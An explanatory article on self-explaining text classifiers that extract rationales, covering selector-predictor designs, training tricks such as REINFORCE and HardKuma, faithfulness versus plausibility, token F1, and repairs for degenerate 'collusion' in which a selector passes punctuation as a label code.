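# Text Classifiers That Explain Their Decisions Through Words, Sentences and Topics

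## What is a self-explaining text classifier, and what is a rationale?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news by subject or reviews into positive and negative. The accurate ones are mostly neural networks, which output a label, or a probability for each label, without showing what in the text produced it. This lack of explanation matters much more for medical records or court files than for spam.

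A self-explaining text classifier is a model whose architecture produces an explanation together with its prediction. The explanation consists of rationales, which are words, sentences or topics in the input that are presented as the reason for the prediction. People can also supply rationales by marking the passages that persuaded them, and much of the research compares these with the model's rationales.

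Take this short film review, invented as an example:

> (1) The photography is beautiful. (2) Both leads are warm and funny. (3) But the plot is simply dreadful. (4) Nothing in the second half follows from the first. (5) I left before the end.

Most people would call the review negative. If a classifier does too, a good explanation of its decision might include the words that carry an opinion, the polarity of each sentence (whether it counts for or against the film) and the topic of each sentence. The table lists these for the review, labelled by hand.

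| Sentence | Opinion words | Polarity | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beautiful | positive | camerawork |
| 2 | warm, funny | positive | acting |
| 3 | dreadful | negative | plot |
| 4 | none | negative | plot |
| 5 | none | negative | overall verdict |

When the review is grouped by topic, the camerawork and acting count in the film's favour, while the plot and overall verdict count against it. A reader could dispute an answer like that. Positive opinion words alone outnumber negative ones three to one.

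### How a neural classifier turns text into a label

Self-explaining classifiers share most of their components with ordinary ones. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical design, and readers can follow its main steps using only sentence 3.

The model first replaces each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers (200 in the experiments) that represents the word. An encoder then processes the sentence in both directions and computes a new vector for each word that also carries information about the words around it, so "dreadful" has different vectors in "simply dreadful" and "not dreadful at all".

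Next the model has to squeeze the word vectors into a single vector for the sentence. It could take a plain average, but then "is" would count as much as "dreadful". Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The model gives each word a score s, which measures how closely the word's vector matches a learned pattern for "informative word", and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

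αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here αₜ is the attention weight of word t, and the sum runs over all the words in the sentence. If the sentence contained only the words "plot", "is" and "dreadful", with scores of 1, 0 and 3, their weights would be about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The sentence vector is the sum of the word vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The model combines the sentence vectors into a document vector, and a final layer turns it into one score per class. Softmax, the formula that produced the attention weights, also converts these scores into probabilities. If the review scores 1.5 for "negative" and −0.5 for "positive", the model gives it a 0.88 probability of being negative. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, which is 0.13 if the label is "negative" and 2.13 if it is "positive". Training adjusts the embeddings,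 the encoder and the attention pattern together to lower the loss over all the documents.

Nobody tells the model to give "dreadful" a weight of 0.84. That weight applies to a vector that the encoder has already mixed with information from neighbouring words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, gives this mixing as a likely reason why attention weights, which many researchers have taken as explanations, do not in general explain predictions faithfully.

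### What a topic model adds

The last column of the table requires a topic model, which finds recurring subjects in a collection of documents without using class labels. The classic example is latent Dirichlet allocation (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003). A topic in this model is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. One topic might give high probability to "plot", "ending" and "script", another to "lens" and "lighting". Each document has its own distribution over topics. The model assumes that each word was produced by drawing a topic from the document's distribution and then drawing a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring from the words which topics probably produced them. The analyst fixes the number of topics in advance, and the model ignores word order. Blei and his co-authors fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news agency articles. In a further article, about a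 foundation's gifts to Lincoln Center and other New York arts institutions, four topics stood out. Because the model ignores word order, it could assign parts of the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to different topics. Blei and his co-authors named the topics themselves after looking at the most probable words, and they make no "epistemological claims" for them beyond their use in describing sets of words. The same caution applies to any explanation built on topics, because the algorithm produces a list of words and a person chooses a label such as "acting". A topic also has no positive or negative polarity of its own, since praise and criticism of a plot can both belong to the same topic.

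### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after the classifier has been trained and without changing it. LIME, a well-known example, makes copies of the film review with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. If the probability of "negative" tends to drop when "dreadful" is missing, the simple model gives "dreadful" a large weight.

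This works with any classifier, which is its main attraction, but the simple model is only an approximation. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that LIME's word weights need not add up to the model's actual output, and that a word absent from the text can still receive a score. SHAP, a rival method, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the words. It avoids some of these faults, but the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of words. The 30-word film review has more than a billion possible subsets of words, so in practice SHAP has to estimate each word's share.

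A self-explaining classifier produces its rationale in the course of making its prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) set the pattern with a model that has two parts, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the full text and outputs a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which words to keep. For sentence 3, the mask 0 0 1 0 0 1 would keep "plot" and "dreadful". The predictor then classifies the text from the kept words alone. The rationale must be short, and it must be enough to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. In the paper's opening example, a beer review gives five stars for the beer's look, and the rationale for that rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

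Another design, HINT, explains a decision through words, sentences and topics at once (Yan, He and Gui, 2022, *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*). In all self-explaining models, training shapes the explanation along with the prediction. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses the same distinction to separate rationale extraction from post-hoc methods, and adds that their aims differ. Work on rationale extraction looks for explanations that people can interpret, while post-hoc methods often aim at mathematical measures of faithfulness.

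A chatbot that labels a review and then writes a sentence about its reasons is a separate case. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) describes such self-explanations as free text from the same model that makes the prediction. The prediction need not depend on that explanation, whereas Lei's predictor receives only the rationale as input.

### "Unsupervised" still means labelled documents

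Papers in this field often describe the learning of rationales as unsupervised. Lei and colleagues mean that nobody shows the model which words belong in a rationale. Their model's only supervision is the scores that reviewers gave each beer for appearance, smell and other aspects, taken from a collection of about 1.5 million reviews. Roughly 1,000 reviews also have human notes on which sentence covers which aspect, which Lei and colleagues kept for testing. HINT likewise needs only documents paired with class labels.

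So for the film review, the model would get the 30 words and the label "negative". It would have to learn on its own that "dreadful" matters, that sentence 4 is a complaint and that sentences 3 and 4 share a subject. Such training data is easy to get, since rating sites supply labelled reviews by the million. But because training rewards only correct labels, a silly rationale that leads to the right label earns the same reward as a sensible one.

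### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rationale that is unrelated to what the review says. A selector-and-predictor model had to judge whether a beer review was positive about the beer's appearance. It correctly answered "positive", but the rationale it selected was a full stop. The selector had come to include a full stop for positive reviews and leave it out for negative ones, and the predictor had learned to rely on that. Liu, Niu and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

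Suppose a classifier for film reviews had learned the same pattern with the labels reversed, so that a selected full stop meant "negative". For the review above, it would select a full stop and predict "negative". An explanation that marks the full stop correctly reports what the predictor used, even though it looks absurd. Readers would find "dreadful" a more plausible explanation, but it would be false because the predictor never received that word.

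The two qualities at stake are usually called plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The full stop is a faithful but implausible explanation, while "dreadful" is plausible but unfaithful. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives a milder example, with two highlighted versions of the same positive film review. One highlights sensible words and the other irrelevant ones, yet both could accurately reflect the models behind them.

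Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. People cannot catch this error by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check it would not have needed an explanation. Human judgement of explanations therefore measures only plausibility. Measuring faithfulness requires tests on the model itself, such as recording how far the predicted probability falls when the rationale is removed (comprehensiveness) or when only the rationale is kept (sufficiency). Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees.

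Their warning also applies to self-explaining models. Liu and colleagues give the common argument that such models are typically more faithful because the prediction rests on the explanation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. The full stop example supports both sides. The predictor did use the full stop, as the argument promises, but the selector had access to the whole review, and we can't tell from the full stop how the selector distinguished good reviews from bad. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), a study of legal texts, still starts from the distinction between the two qualities.

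### Scoring agreement with people

The usual measure of plausibility is the overlap between the words a model selects and the words people marked. Sentence 3 has six words: "But the plot is simply dreadful". Say a person marks the last four, "plot is simply dreadful", and the model selects three, "But", "simply" and "dreadful". Two words are on both lists. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, 2/3 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the person's words that the model found, 2/4 or 0.50. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

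F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

A token is a word or a punctuation mark; the example leaves out the full stop. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, which penalises a model that selects everything. If the person marked only those four words in the whole review and the model selected all 30, recall would be perfect and precision would be 0.13. The ordinary average would be 0.57, but F1 would be 0.24.

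A token F1 of 1.0 is not a realistic target, because people disagree about which words to mark. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, the average F1 was 0.80 on film reviews and 0.62 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. They also note that agreement with human marks does not establish that the model relied on those words. For example, a post-hoc method that always highlighted the most negative adjective would score well on negative film reviews even if the classifier based its decisions on full stops. Token F1 is still in use. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026), for instance, uses it to measure the plausibility of text rationales.

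### Why marked words are not enough for a long document

A list of words with their scores would fully explain a classifier that only added up a score for each word. Neural classifiers combine words into sentences and sentences into documents, and a list of words leaves out how they do this. In the film review, the highlighted words are "beautiful", "warm", "funny" and "dreadful". They show that the review is mixed, which was already obvious, but not why one negative word outweighed three positive ones. Part of the reason is in sentences 4 and 5, which contain no opinion words to highlight.

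Real reviews are much longer. In the IMDB film reviews that Yang and colleagues used, the average review has 14 sentences and about 326 words, and the longest has 2,802 words. A selector that kept a tenth of the average review would show the reader about 33 separate words. Many of them would be misleading. Yang and colleagues observe that "good" appears in reviews with the lowest rating, either because the writer liked one part of the product or because the phrase was "not good". Whole sentences can mislead as well. In one restaurant review in their paper, the writer says they don't even like scallops, which sounds like a complaint, but then calls these scallops amazing.

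Yan and colleagues argue for HINT on these grounds, using a six-sentence IMDB review as an example. HINT labels one sentence as negative about the actors' performance and another as negative about an inconsistent plot. They point out that a word-level method would miss the words that identify those subjects, because those words alone have little to do with the class. The word "plot", for example, is no more negative than positive, but without it a reader can't tell what the reviewer found dreadful.

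## How can a classifier learn which words matter when nobody has marked them?

Class labels give indirect evidence about which words matter. If a classifier can still predict a review's label after most of the words are removed, the remaining words must be informative enough. Lei and colleagues built a training method on this idea in 2016. Methods from 2019 and 2020 mostly kept the idea but changed how the model learns to select words.

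### From text to mask to label

Take the four-word review "the acting was dreadful", with the label "negative". One round of training goes like this:

1. The selector reads all four words and gives each one a probability of being kept. Early in training these might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.
2. A random draw turns the probabilities into a mask, as if by flipping four weighted coins. The mask 0 0 0 1, which keeps only "dreadful", comes up with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34.
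3. The predictor receives only the kept words and outputs a probability for each class.
4. The training procedure compares the output with the label and adjusts both networks.

Because the mask is random, the model tries many rationales for the same review. Masks that keep "dreadful" tend to lead to better predictions than masks that keep "the", and the adjustments in step 4 make the better masks more likely. This takes time because the predictor has not yet learned what "dreadful" indicates either. When Lei and colleagues trained a model on the smell of beers, its early rationales were poor and improved only after several passes through the data.

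Lei and colleagues tried two kinds of selector. The simpler one reads the whole text, then decides separately whether to select each word. The other goes through the words in order and takes its earlier choices into account, which makes it easier to pick out a phrase.

### What a rationale costs

If the label were the only thing that counted, the selector could keep every word and the model would be an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues therefore added two penalties:

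cost = label loss + λ₁ × (number of kept words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped)

The settings λ₁ and λ₂ weight the penalties that favor short rationales and unbroken phrases, respectively. Lei and colleagues were predicting star ratings, so their label loss was the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) restated the objective for classes, using the negative log probability of the correct label as the loss.

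Suppose λ₁ is 0.05 and λ₂ is zero for now. The table gives the cost of three possible masks, with invented probabilities.

| Kept words | Probability of "negative" | Label loss | Length penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.155 |
| all four | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.20 | 0.251 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

"Dreadful" alone gives the lowest total loss. The other three words raise the probability of the correct label a little, which reduces the label loss by 0.054, but they add 0.15 in penalties. No four-word rationale could do better here, because four words add a penalty of 0.20 even if the predictor is completely certain.

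The outcome depends heavily on λ₁. At 0.01 per word, the full sentence has a total loss of 0.091 and "dreadful" has 0.115, so the model should keep everything. At 0.60 per word, the loss for "dreadful" rises to 0.705, and the empty rationale has the lowest loss. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) found that, in practice, jointly trained selectors and predictors tended to end up selecting either the complete text or nothing.

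The continuity penalty separates masks of equal length. "Was dreadful" (0 0 1 1) switches once, while "acting" plus "dreadful" (0 1 0 1) switches three times. The penalty can also favor keeping the whole sentence over a single word. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for the beer reviews, which would make it 0.10 in the example. "Dreadful" alone would then have a loss of 0.255, slightly more than the full sentence, which stays at 0.251 because it never switches. A long review has much less of this problem, because keeping all of it adds far more to the loss than a few switches do.

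The label loss also has an interpretation in information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in this case how much the rationale Z reveals about the label Y. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, set out the link, which amounts to a lower bound:

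I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − average label loss

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the review. With two equally common classes and natural logarithms, it is 0.693. If the average label loss over all reviews were 0.105, the rationales would carry at least 0.588 of the available 0.693. With empty rationales, the bound is zero. Lowering the label loss therefore raises the minimum amount of information the rationales must carry about the label. But the bound doesn't depend on how they carry it, so a full stop that the selector includes only for positive reviews counts as much as the word "delicious".

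### The beer reviews

Lei and colleagues used beer reviews that McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky had collected from the rating website BeerAdvocate in 2012. The reviews became a standard test for rationale extraction. They average 145 words and give up to five stars each for appearance, smell, palate, taste and the beer overall. The text usually covers several of these aspects, so a model that predicts the rating for smell has to find the part about smell.

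The ratings make this harder because a beer that smells good usually also tastes good. The correlation between two aspects averages 63.5% and reaches 79.1% for taste and the overall score, so a model could predict the smell rating quite well from sentences about taste. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other four scores and kept the reviews where that prediction was furthest off. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. They left out taste because it was still too strongly correlated with the overall score.

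Lei and colleagues used 994 annotated test reviews and counted a selected word as correct if it fell inside a sentence about the right aspect. Their better selector kept 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. Its precision was 96% for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate, compared with 81%, 88% and 65% for an attention model that selected a similar number of its highest-weighted words.

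These are good results for a model trained with only ratings as labels, but the measure is lenient. It counts a word as correct if it is in the right sentence, even if the word doesn't describe the beer, so a full stop at the end of a sentence about smell would count.

Short rationales reduced accuracy only slightly. With the full text, the best network had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on ratings scaled from 0 to 1, a typical error of just under half a star, and the rationale model came close to that using a small part of each review. Lei and colleagues also tried the method for finding similar questions on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Rationales with about 12% of the words worked slightly better than the full question bodies, probably because the bodies contain so much irrelevant detail.

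The dataset has stayed in use, with some changes. Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2024) made the task binary for *MARE*, a system that extracts rationales for several aspects at once. They labelled scaled ratings of 0.6 and above as positive and those of 0.4 and below as negative. The human annotations still appeared only in the test set.

### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks training

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each adjustable number in the network went up slightly. This works for the predictor, since a small change in its numbers slightly changes the output, but not for the selector. Suppose the selector gives "dreadful" a probability of 0.60 and the draw keeps the word. At 0.61 the same draw would also have kept it, so the predictor's input and the loss would be the same. The gradient through the mask is therefore zero, and the selector learns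 nothing from it.

The average loss over all possible masks changes smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it means running the predictor on every mask. A four-word text has only 16 masks, while a 145-word beer review has about 4 × 10⁴³.

**REINFORCE.** Lei and colleagues used a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient from a few random masks. It rests on an identity:

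gradient of the average cost = average of [cost of the mask × gradient of log p(mask)]

Here p(mask) is the probability the selector gives the mask. The right-hand side is an average over masks, so we can estimate it from a few draws. The estimates are correct on average but very noisy. In the four-word review, suppose the selector always drops the first three words and keeps "dreadful" with probability 0.6. The true slope of the average cost is 0.155 − 0.693 = −0.54, so a higher probability lowers the cost. If the draw keeps the word, the estimated slope is 0.155 / 0.6 = 0.26. If it drops the word, the estimate is −0.693 / 0.4 = −1.73. These average out to −0.54, but the draw keeps the word six times out of ten, and each time the estimate pushes the selector in the wrong direction.

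The noise also caused problems in practice. When Jain and colleagues trained a version of the 2016 model five times on short film-review sentences, changing only the random starting point, its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

**Gumbel-softmax.** Paranjape and colleagues also found REINFORCE unstable and replaced the yes-or-no choice with a soft one during training:

m = sigmoid((s + g) / τ)

The selector's score for the item is s, g is random noise from a fixed distribution, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how close the mask value m comes to 0 or 1. With s = 1, g = 0.4 and τ = 0.7, m is 0.88. At τ = 0.1, it would be above 0.999. Because the randomness now comes from outside the network, a small rise in s slightly raises m, and the gradient can pass back to the selector. But m never reaches exactly zero, so during training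 the predictor still receives scaled-down versions of the words the mask is meant to remove.

**HardKuma.** Bastings and colleagues wanted a mask that could be exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still let gradients through. They started from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape settings, a and b. The selector chooses a and b for every word, and the mask value comes out in three steps:

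1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
2. Stretch the result so that it can fall slightly outside the range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1: t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Cut off whatever sticks out, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

With a and b both at 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06 and a mask value of 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08 and a mask value of 1. About 16% of draws give a mask value of exactly 0, 21% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. The gradient of the label loss passes through the draws in between. A simple formula gives the probability of an exact zero, so the expected length of the rationale is also easy to compute and differentiate.

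That let Bastings and colleagues set a target length, such as 13% of the words, instead of guessing λ₁. Training then adjusts the penalty until the selector meets the target. On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98% for appearance, 97% for smell and 90% for palate, compared with 95%, 95% and 81% for their own copy of the 2016 model at the same lengths. When they tried to set a target for the older model, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected all the words.

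HardKuma masks can stay fractional even after training. If a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a word, the predictor receives a weakened version of that word. The highlighted text then shows which words the predictor received but not how much each was weakened.

### Paying for information instead of words

A length penalty always favours dropping one more word. Paranjape and colleagues replaced it with a term from the information bottleneck, a theory of compression from 1999. The aim is a rationale that reveals as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the text. Their selector works on whole sentences, and their loss is:

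loss = label loss + β × Σⱼ KL(θⱼ ‖ π)

The selector keeps sentence j with probability θⱼ, and π is the share of sentences the user wants to keep. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(θ ‖ π) = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

Suppose π is 0.2. The penalty is zero for a sentence with θ = 0.2. Raising θ to 0.9 increases the penalty to 1.15, so the sentence needs to improve the prediction a good deal to make up for it. Lowering θ to 0.01 also increases the penalty, to 0.18, whereas it would reduce a length penalty. The term therefore pulls the selector towards the target share from both sides.

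In the experiments, the bottleneck model kept close to the target share of sentences. For questions about short passages, with a target of 25%, it kept 26% on average. A rival model with a length penalty that switched off below the target kept only 11%. On yes/no questions, with a target of 20%, the bottleneck model kept 22% and the rival kept 4%.

The theory alone does not guarantee short rationales. The KL term makes the mask less dependent on the text, and a mask that keeps every word doesn't depend on the text at all. Paranjape and colleagues avoided this by fixing π below one half. When they learned π during training without a further penalty, it rose to between 0.96 and 0.98.

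Using short rationales still lowered performance. On film reviews, the bottleneck model scored 84.0, against 91.0 for a model that read the full text. On a fact-checking task the gap was much smaller, 88.8 against 89.5, but there the bottleneck model was trained with evidence that people had marked in a quarter of the examples.

The version that learned rationales from labels alone still needed marked examples to choose its settings. Paranjape and colleagues picked these settings, including π, which controls how long the rationales are, by how well the resulting rationales matched human ones. For the beer reviews, they did this on the test set, the only part with annotations, so the agreement scores there are probably somewhat too high.

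### One mask value for each word in the vocabulary

The selectors described so far evaluate each word in context. Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, introduced a simpler method called VMASK, a layer that fits between the word embeddings and the rest of any neural classifier. It gives each word in the vocabulary a single probability of being kept, regardless of context. "Dreadful" gets the same probability in "simply dreadful" and "not dreadful at all", so the layers above must distinguish the two meanings.

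VMASK also comes from the information bottleneck, but with a target probability of 0.5 for every word. With this target, the KL term reduces to a reward for uncertainty, which is highest at 0.5. Each word's probability therefore starts out neutral and moves only if that helps the model predict the labels. In a model that Chen and Ji trained on Yelp reviews, the most important sentiment words ended up above 0.8, even rare ones such as "craveable", while the ten most frequent words stayed around 0.5.

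During training, VMASK keeps or deletes words at random. After training, it multiplies each word's embedding by the probability of keeping that word, so a word like "the" still reaches the classifier at about half strength. VMASK therefore ranks words by importance but removes none, and the classifier can still use all of them.

This may be why it didn't reduce accuracy. Chen and Ji added it to three types of classifier on seven datasets, and accuracy improved at least slightly in all 21 combinations. On long film reviews, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.1% for one network and from 91.8% to 93.0% for another. They also reduced each text to its two highest-ranked words. Two of the three classifiers still gave the same label as for the full text about 80% of the time. That is high for reviews of 268 words, although guessing between two classes would agree about half the time.

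### Training the two parts separately

Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, avoids the gradient problem by training the selector and predictor separately. First, an ordinary classifier learns from the full texts. A scoring method, such as attention weights or gradients, then ranks the words in each text by their importance to that classifier, and a simple rule extracts either the top-ranked words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage. Finally, a new predictor learns the labels from the extracts alone.

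In FRESH, the importance scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier. If attention weights misrepresent what that classifier used, the extracts may be badly chosen, which makes FRESH less accurate, but the final predictor still uses only the extracts.

Jain and colleagues rebuilt both FRESH and the 2016 design around BERT, a pretrained language model. The table compares the best version of each, using F1 averaged over the classes.

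| Task | Text kept | Full text | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Answers about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH's scores also varied much less. On single sentences, its best version scored between 0.80 and 0.82 over five runs. HardKuma did worse than both on every task where Jain and colleagues reported a score for it, which seems to contradict the results on beer reviews. The comparison may be unfair to HardKuma, which replaces dropped words with zeros. Jain and colleagues suspect that this disrupts models like BERT when their lower layers stay fixed, as they did here.

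A score close to the full-text score does not prove that the extracts were well chosen. Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify film reviews from extracts. The participants were right 92% of the time with passages chosen by FRESH and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. The reviews average 728 words, so a 30% extract averages more than 200 words, and almost any passage that long shows whether the reviewer liked the film.

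### What the design guarantees

If the mask contains only zeros and ones and a separate predictor receives only the kept words, changing the dropped words can affect the prediction only by changing the mask. For example, if the mask keeps only "dreadful" from "the acting was dreadful", replacing "acting" with "music" leaves the prediction the same as long as the mask doesn't change.

That condition matters because the selector reads the whole text. Replacing "acting", a word outside the rationale, could lead the selector to drop "dreadful", which might change the prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily explain why it selected a particular passage or how the predictor got from that passage to the label.

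The design also doesn't guarantee a complete rationale. In "the acting was dreadful and the plot was awful", either adjective might be enough for a confident prediction. If "dreadful" alone gives a probability of 0.90, then with a penalty of 0.05 per word, the model should add "awful" only if doing so raises the probability above about 0.946. If "awful" is left out, a reader could wrongly conclude that the plot made no difference.

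Some versions don't meet the conditions. VMASK and fractional HardKuma masks weaken words without removing them, so the predictor still receives them. HardKuma also replaces each dropped word with a zero, so the predictor could in principle infer the length of the review. MARE starts deleting words only after a certain layer of the network, when the encoder has already mixed information from all the words.

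Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) dropped this restriction in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, partly because classifiers that see only rationales often lose accuracy. They trained a single model to classify the full text and mark its rationale in the same pass. Their training rewards rationales from which the model can recover the label, but the classifier can use every word, so only tests can establish how faithful those rationales are.

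## Why do these models select misleading words, and which repairs work?

Training rewards any selection of words that leads to the right label, even if the words are irrelevant. For example, one model kept a full stop for positive beer reviews and left it out for negative ones. The selected words, or rationale, can also mislead because the predictor has adapted to a poor selection, because the ratings for different aspects rise and fall together, or because the vectors for the kept words contain information about the dropped ones. Researchers have proposed repairs for all of these problems. They usually judge a repair by token F1, which measures how well the rationale overlaps with the words humans marked, but this score can improve without the explanation becoming more faithful.

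### Collusion

Researchers call the full stop case collusion, or degeneration. The code emerges from training, and neither network intends it. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how it starts. Early on, the selector picks words more or less at random and may keep a hyphen in some negative reviews. The predictor learns to associate the hyphen with the negative label. Keeping hyphens in negative reviews then lowers the loss, so the selector does it more often. In the paper's example, a reviewer complains that a beer smells of stale cereal. The 2016 design of Lei and colleagues correctly predicts a negative aroma rating, but its rationale is a single hyphen.

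Cleaner data would not stop these models from selecting misleading words, because the selector itself can create a correlation between the text it selects and the label. This is the central point of Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper. Suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. If the selector keeps a full stop in 900 of the positive reviews and 100 of the negative ones, 90% of the reviews with a selected full stop are positive.

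To test how little information a predictor needs, another experiment trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a predictor on these more or less random extracts. For beer aroma, the predictor reached about 95% accuracy. An ordinary classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same extracts, so they contained little real evidence. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidents of the training data. The selector had no incentive to pass the predictor a code, so the experiment does not measure how common collusion is.

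In 2019, Yu, Chang, Zhang and Jaakkola proposed adding a second predictor that reads only the dropped words. As Brinner and Zarrieß explain, this predictor learns to predict the label, while the selector learns to make it fail. If the selector keeps only the full stop from a positive review, the second predictor receives all the words of praise and easily predicts "positive", which raises the selector's loss. This also discourages incomplete rationales. If the selector keeps only "dreadful" from "the acting was dreadful and the plot was awful", the second predictor can still use "awful". But the selector could keep the full stop along with all the opinion words, and the main predictor could still rely on the full stop.

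Brinner and Zarrieß rebuilt the two-player and three-player designs with BERT and measured both agreement and faithfulness. On film reviews, the third player raised comprehensiveness from 0.21 to 0.35, while token F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.42. On abstracts about invasive species, comprehensiveness rose from 0.37 to 0.47 and token F1 barely moved. Sufficiency got slightly worse on both datasets. So the third player made rationales more complete without making them look more human. (These scores average over many rationale lengths, so they are not comparable with the beer results below.)

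Folded Rationalization (FR) uses one encoder to select words and predict the label. The encoder reads the full review, and a small layer on top gives each word a probability of being kept. The same encoder then reads the kept words, and another small layer predicts the label. In the 2016 design, the predictor has its own encoder, which only ever sees rationales and can learn to predict labels from hyphens. FR's encoder must also represent whole reviews well enough to choose words from them.

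Liu and colleagues offer a proof that FR's predictor should make the same prediction from any meaningless rationale, whether a hyphen or a comma. The proof assumes that training has found the best possible solution. They also infer from two equal predictions that the selector made the same choices, although different rationales can lead to the same prediction. The proof therefore helps motivate FR but doesn't guarantee that it behaves this way.

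The FR paper provides better evidence in an experiment that starts training from a deliberately skewed selector. On reviews of palate, the 2016 design's token F1 fell from 43.9 to 8.8 while its accuracy stayed near 87%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. FR's token F1 fell only from 59.6 to 51.0. This is evidence that FR resists collusion in particular, although token F1 still measures agreement with the words people marked.

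**Adversarial inspection.** The 2025 paper's method, A2I, adds an attacker, another selector with the opposite goal. Given a negative review, the attacker searches for an extract that makes the predictor answer "positive". If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", this is easy, because negative reviews contain full stops too. If the predictor relies on real praise, such extracts are harder to find. A2I then trains the predictor to give each class a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives one of the attacker's extracts.

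A mixed review looks like a problem for this. A negative review may contain some real praise, and the predictor would then learn to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate where training should settle. If the selector finds praise in a share P₁ of positive reviews, and the attacker finds it in a share P₂ of negative ones, the predictor should end up giving praise this probability of being positive:

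1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

If praise is equally common in both classes, the result is 0.75. If it is half as common in negative reviews, the result is 0.83. The predictor becomes less confident but still gives the right answer.

Liu and colleagues tested A2I on three aspects of beer at three rationale lengths. In all nine settings, it achieved a higher token F1 than both the 2016 design (by 0.9 to 9.0 points) and FR (by up to 6.9 points), so FR had not fully solved the problem. These text results all come from a single random seed.

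The attacks provide evidence that doesn't depend on annotators and, unlike token F1, directly test what the predictor responds to. The attacker had a high success rate against the 2016 design and a rate of about 50% against the version with A2I. However, the repaired predictor had been trained against the same attacker, so some resistance was to be expected. Liu and colleagues did not measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

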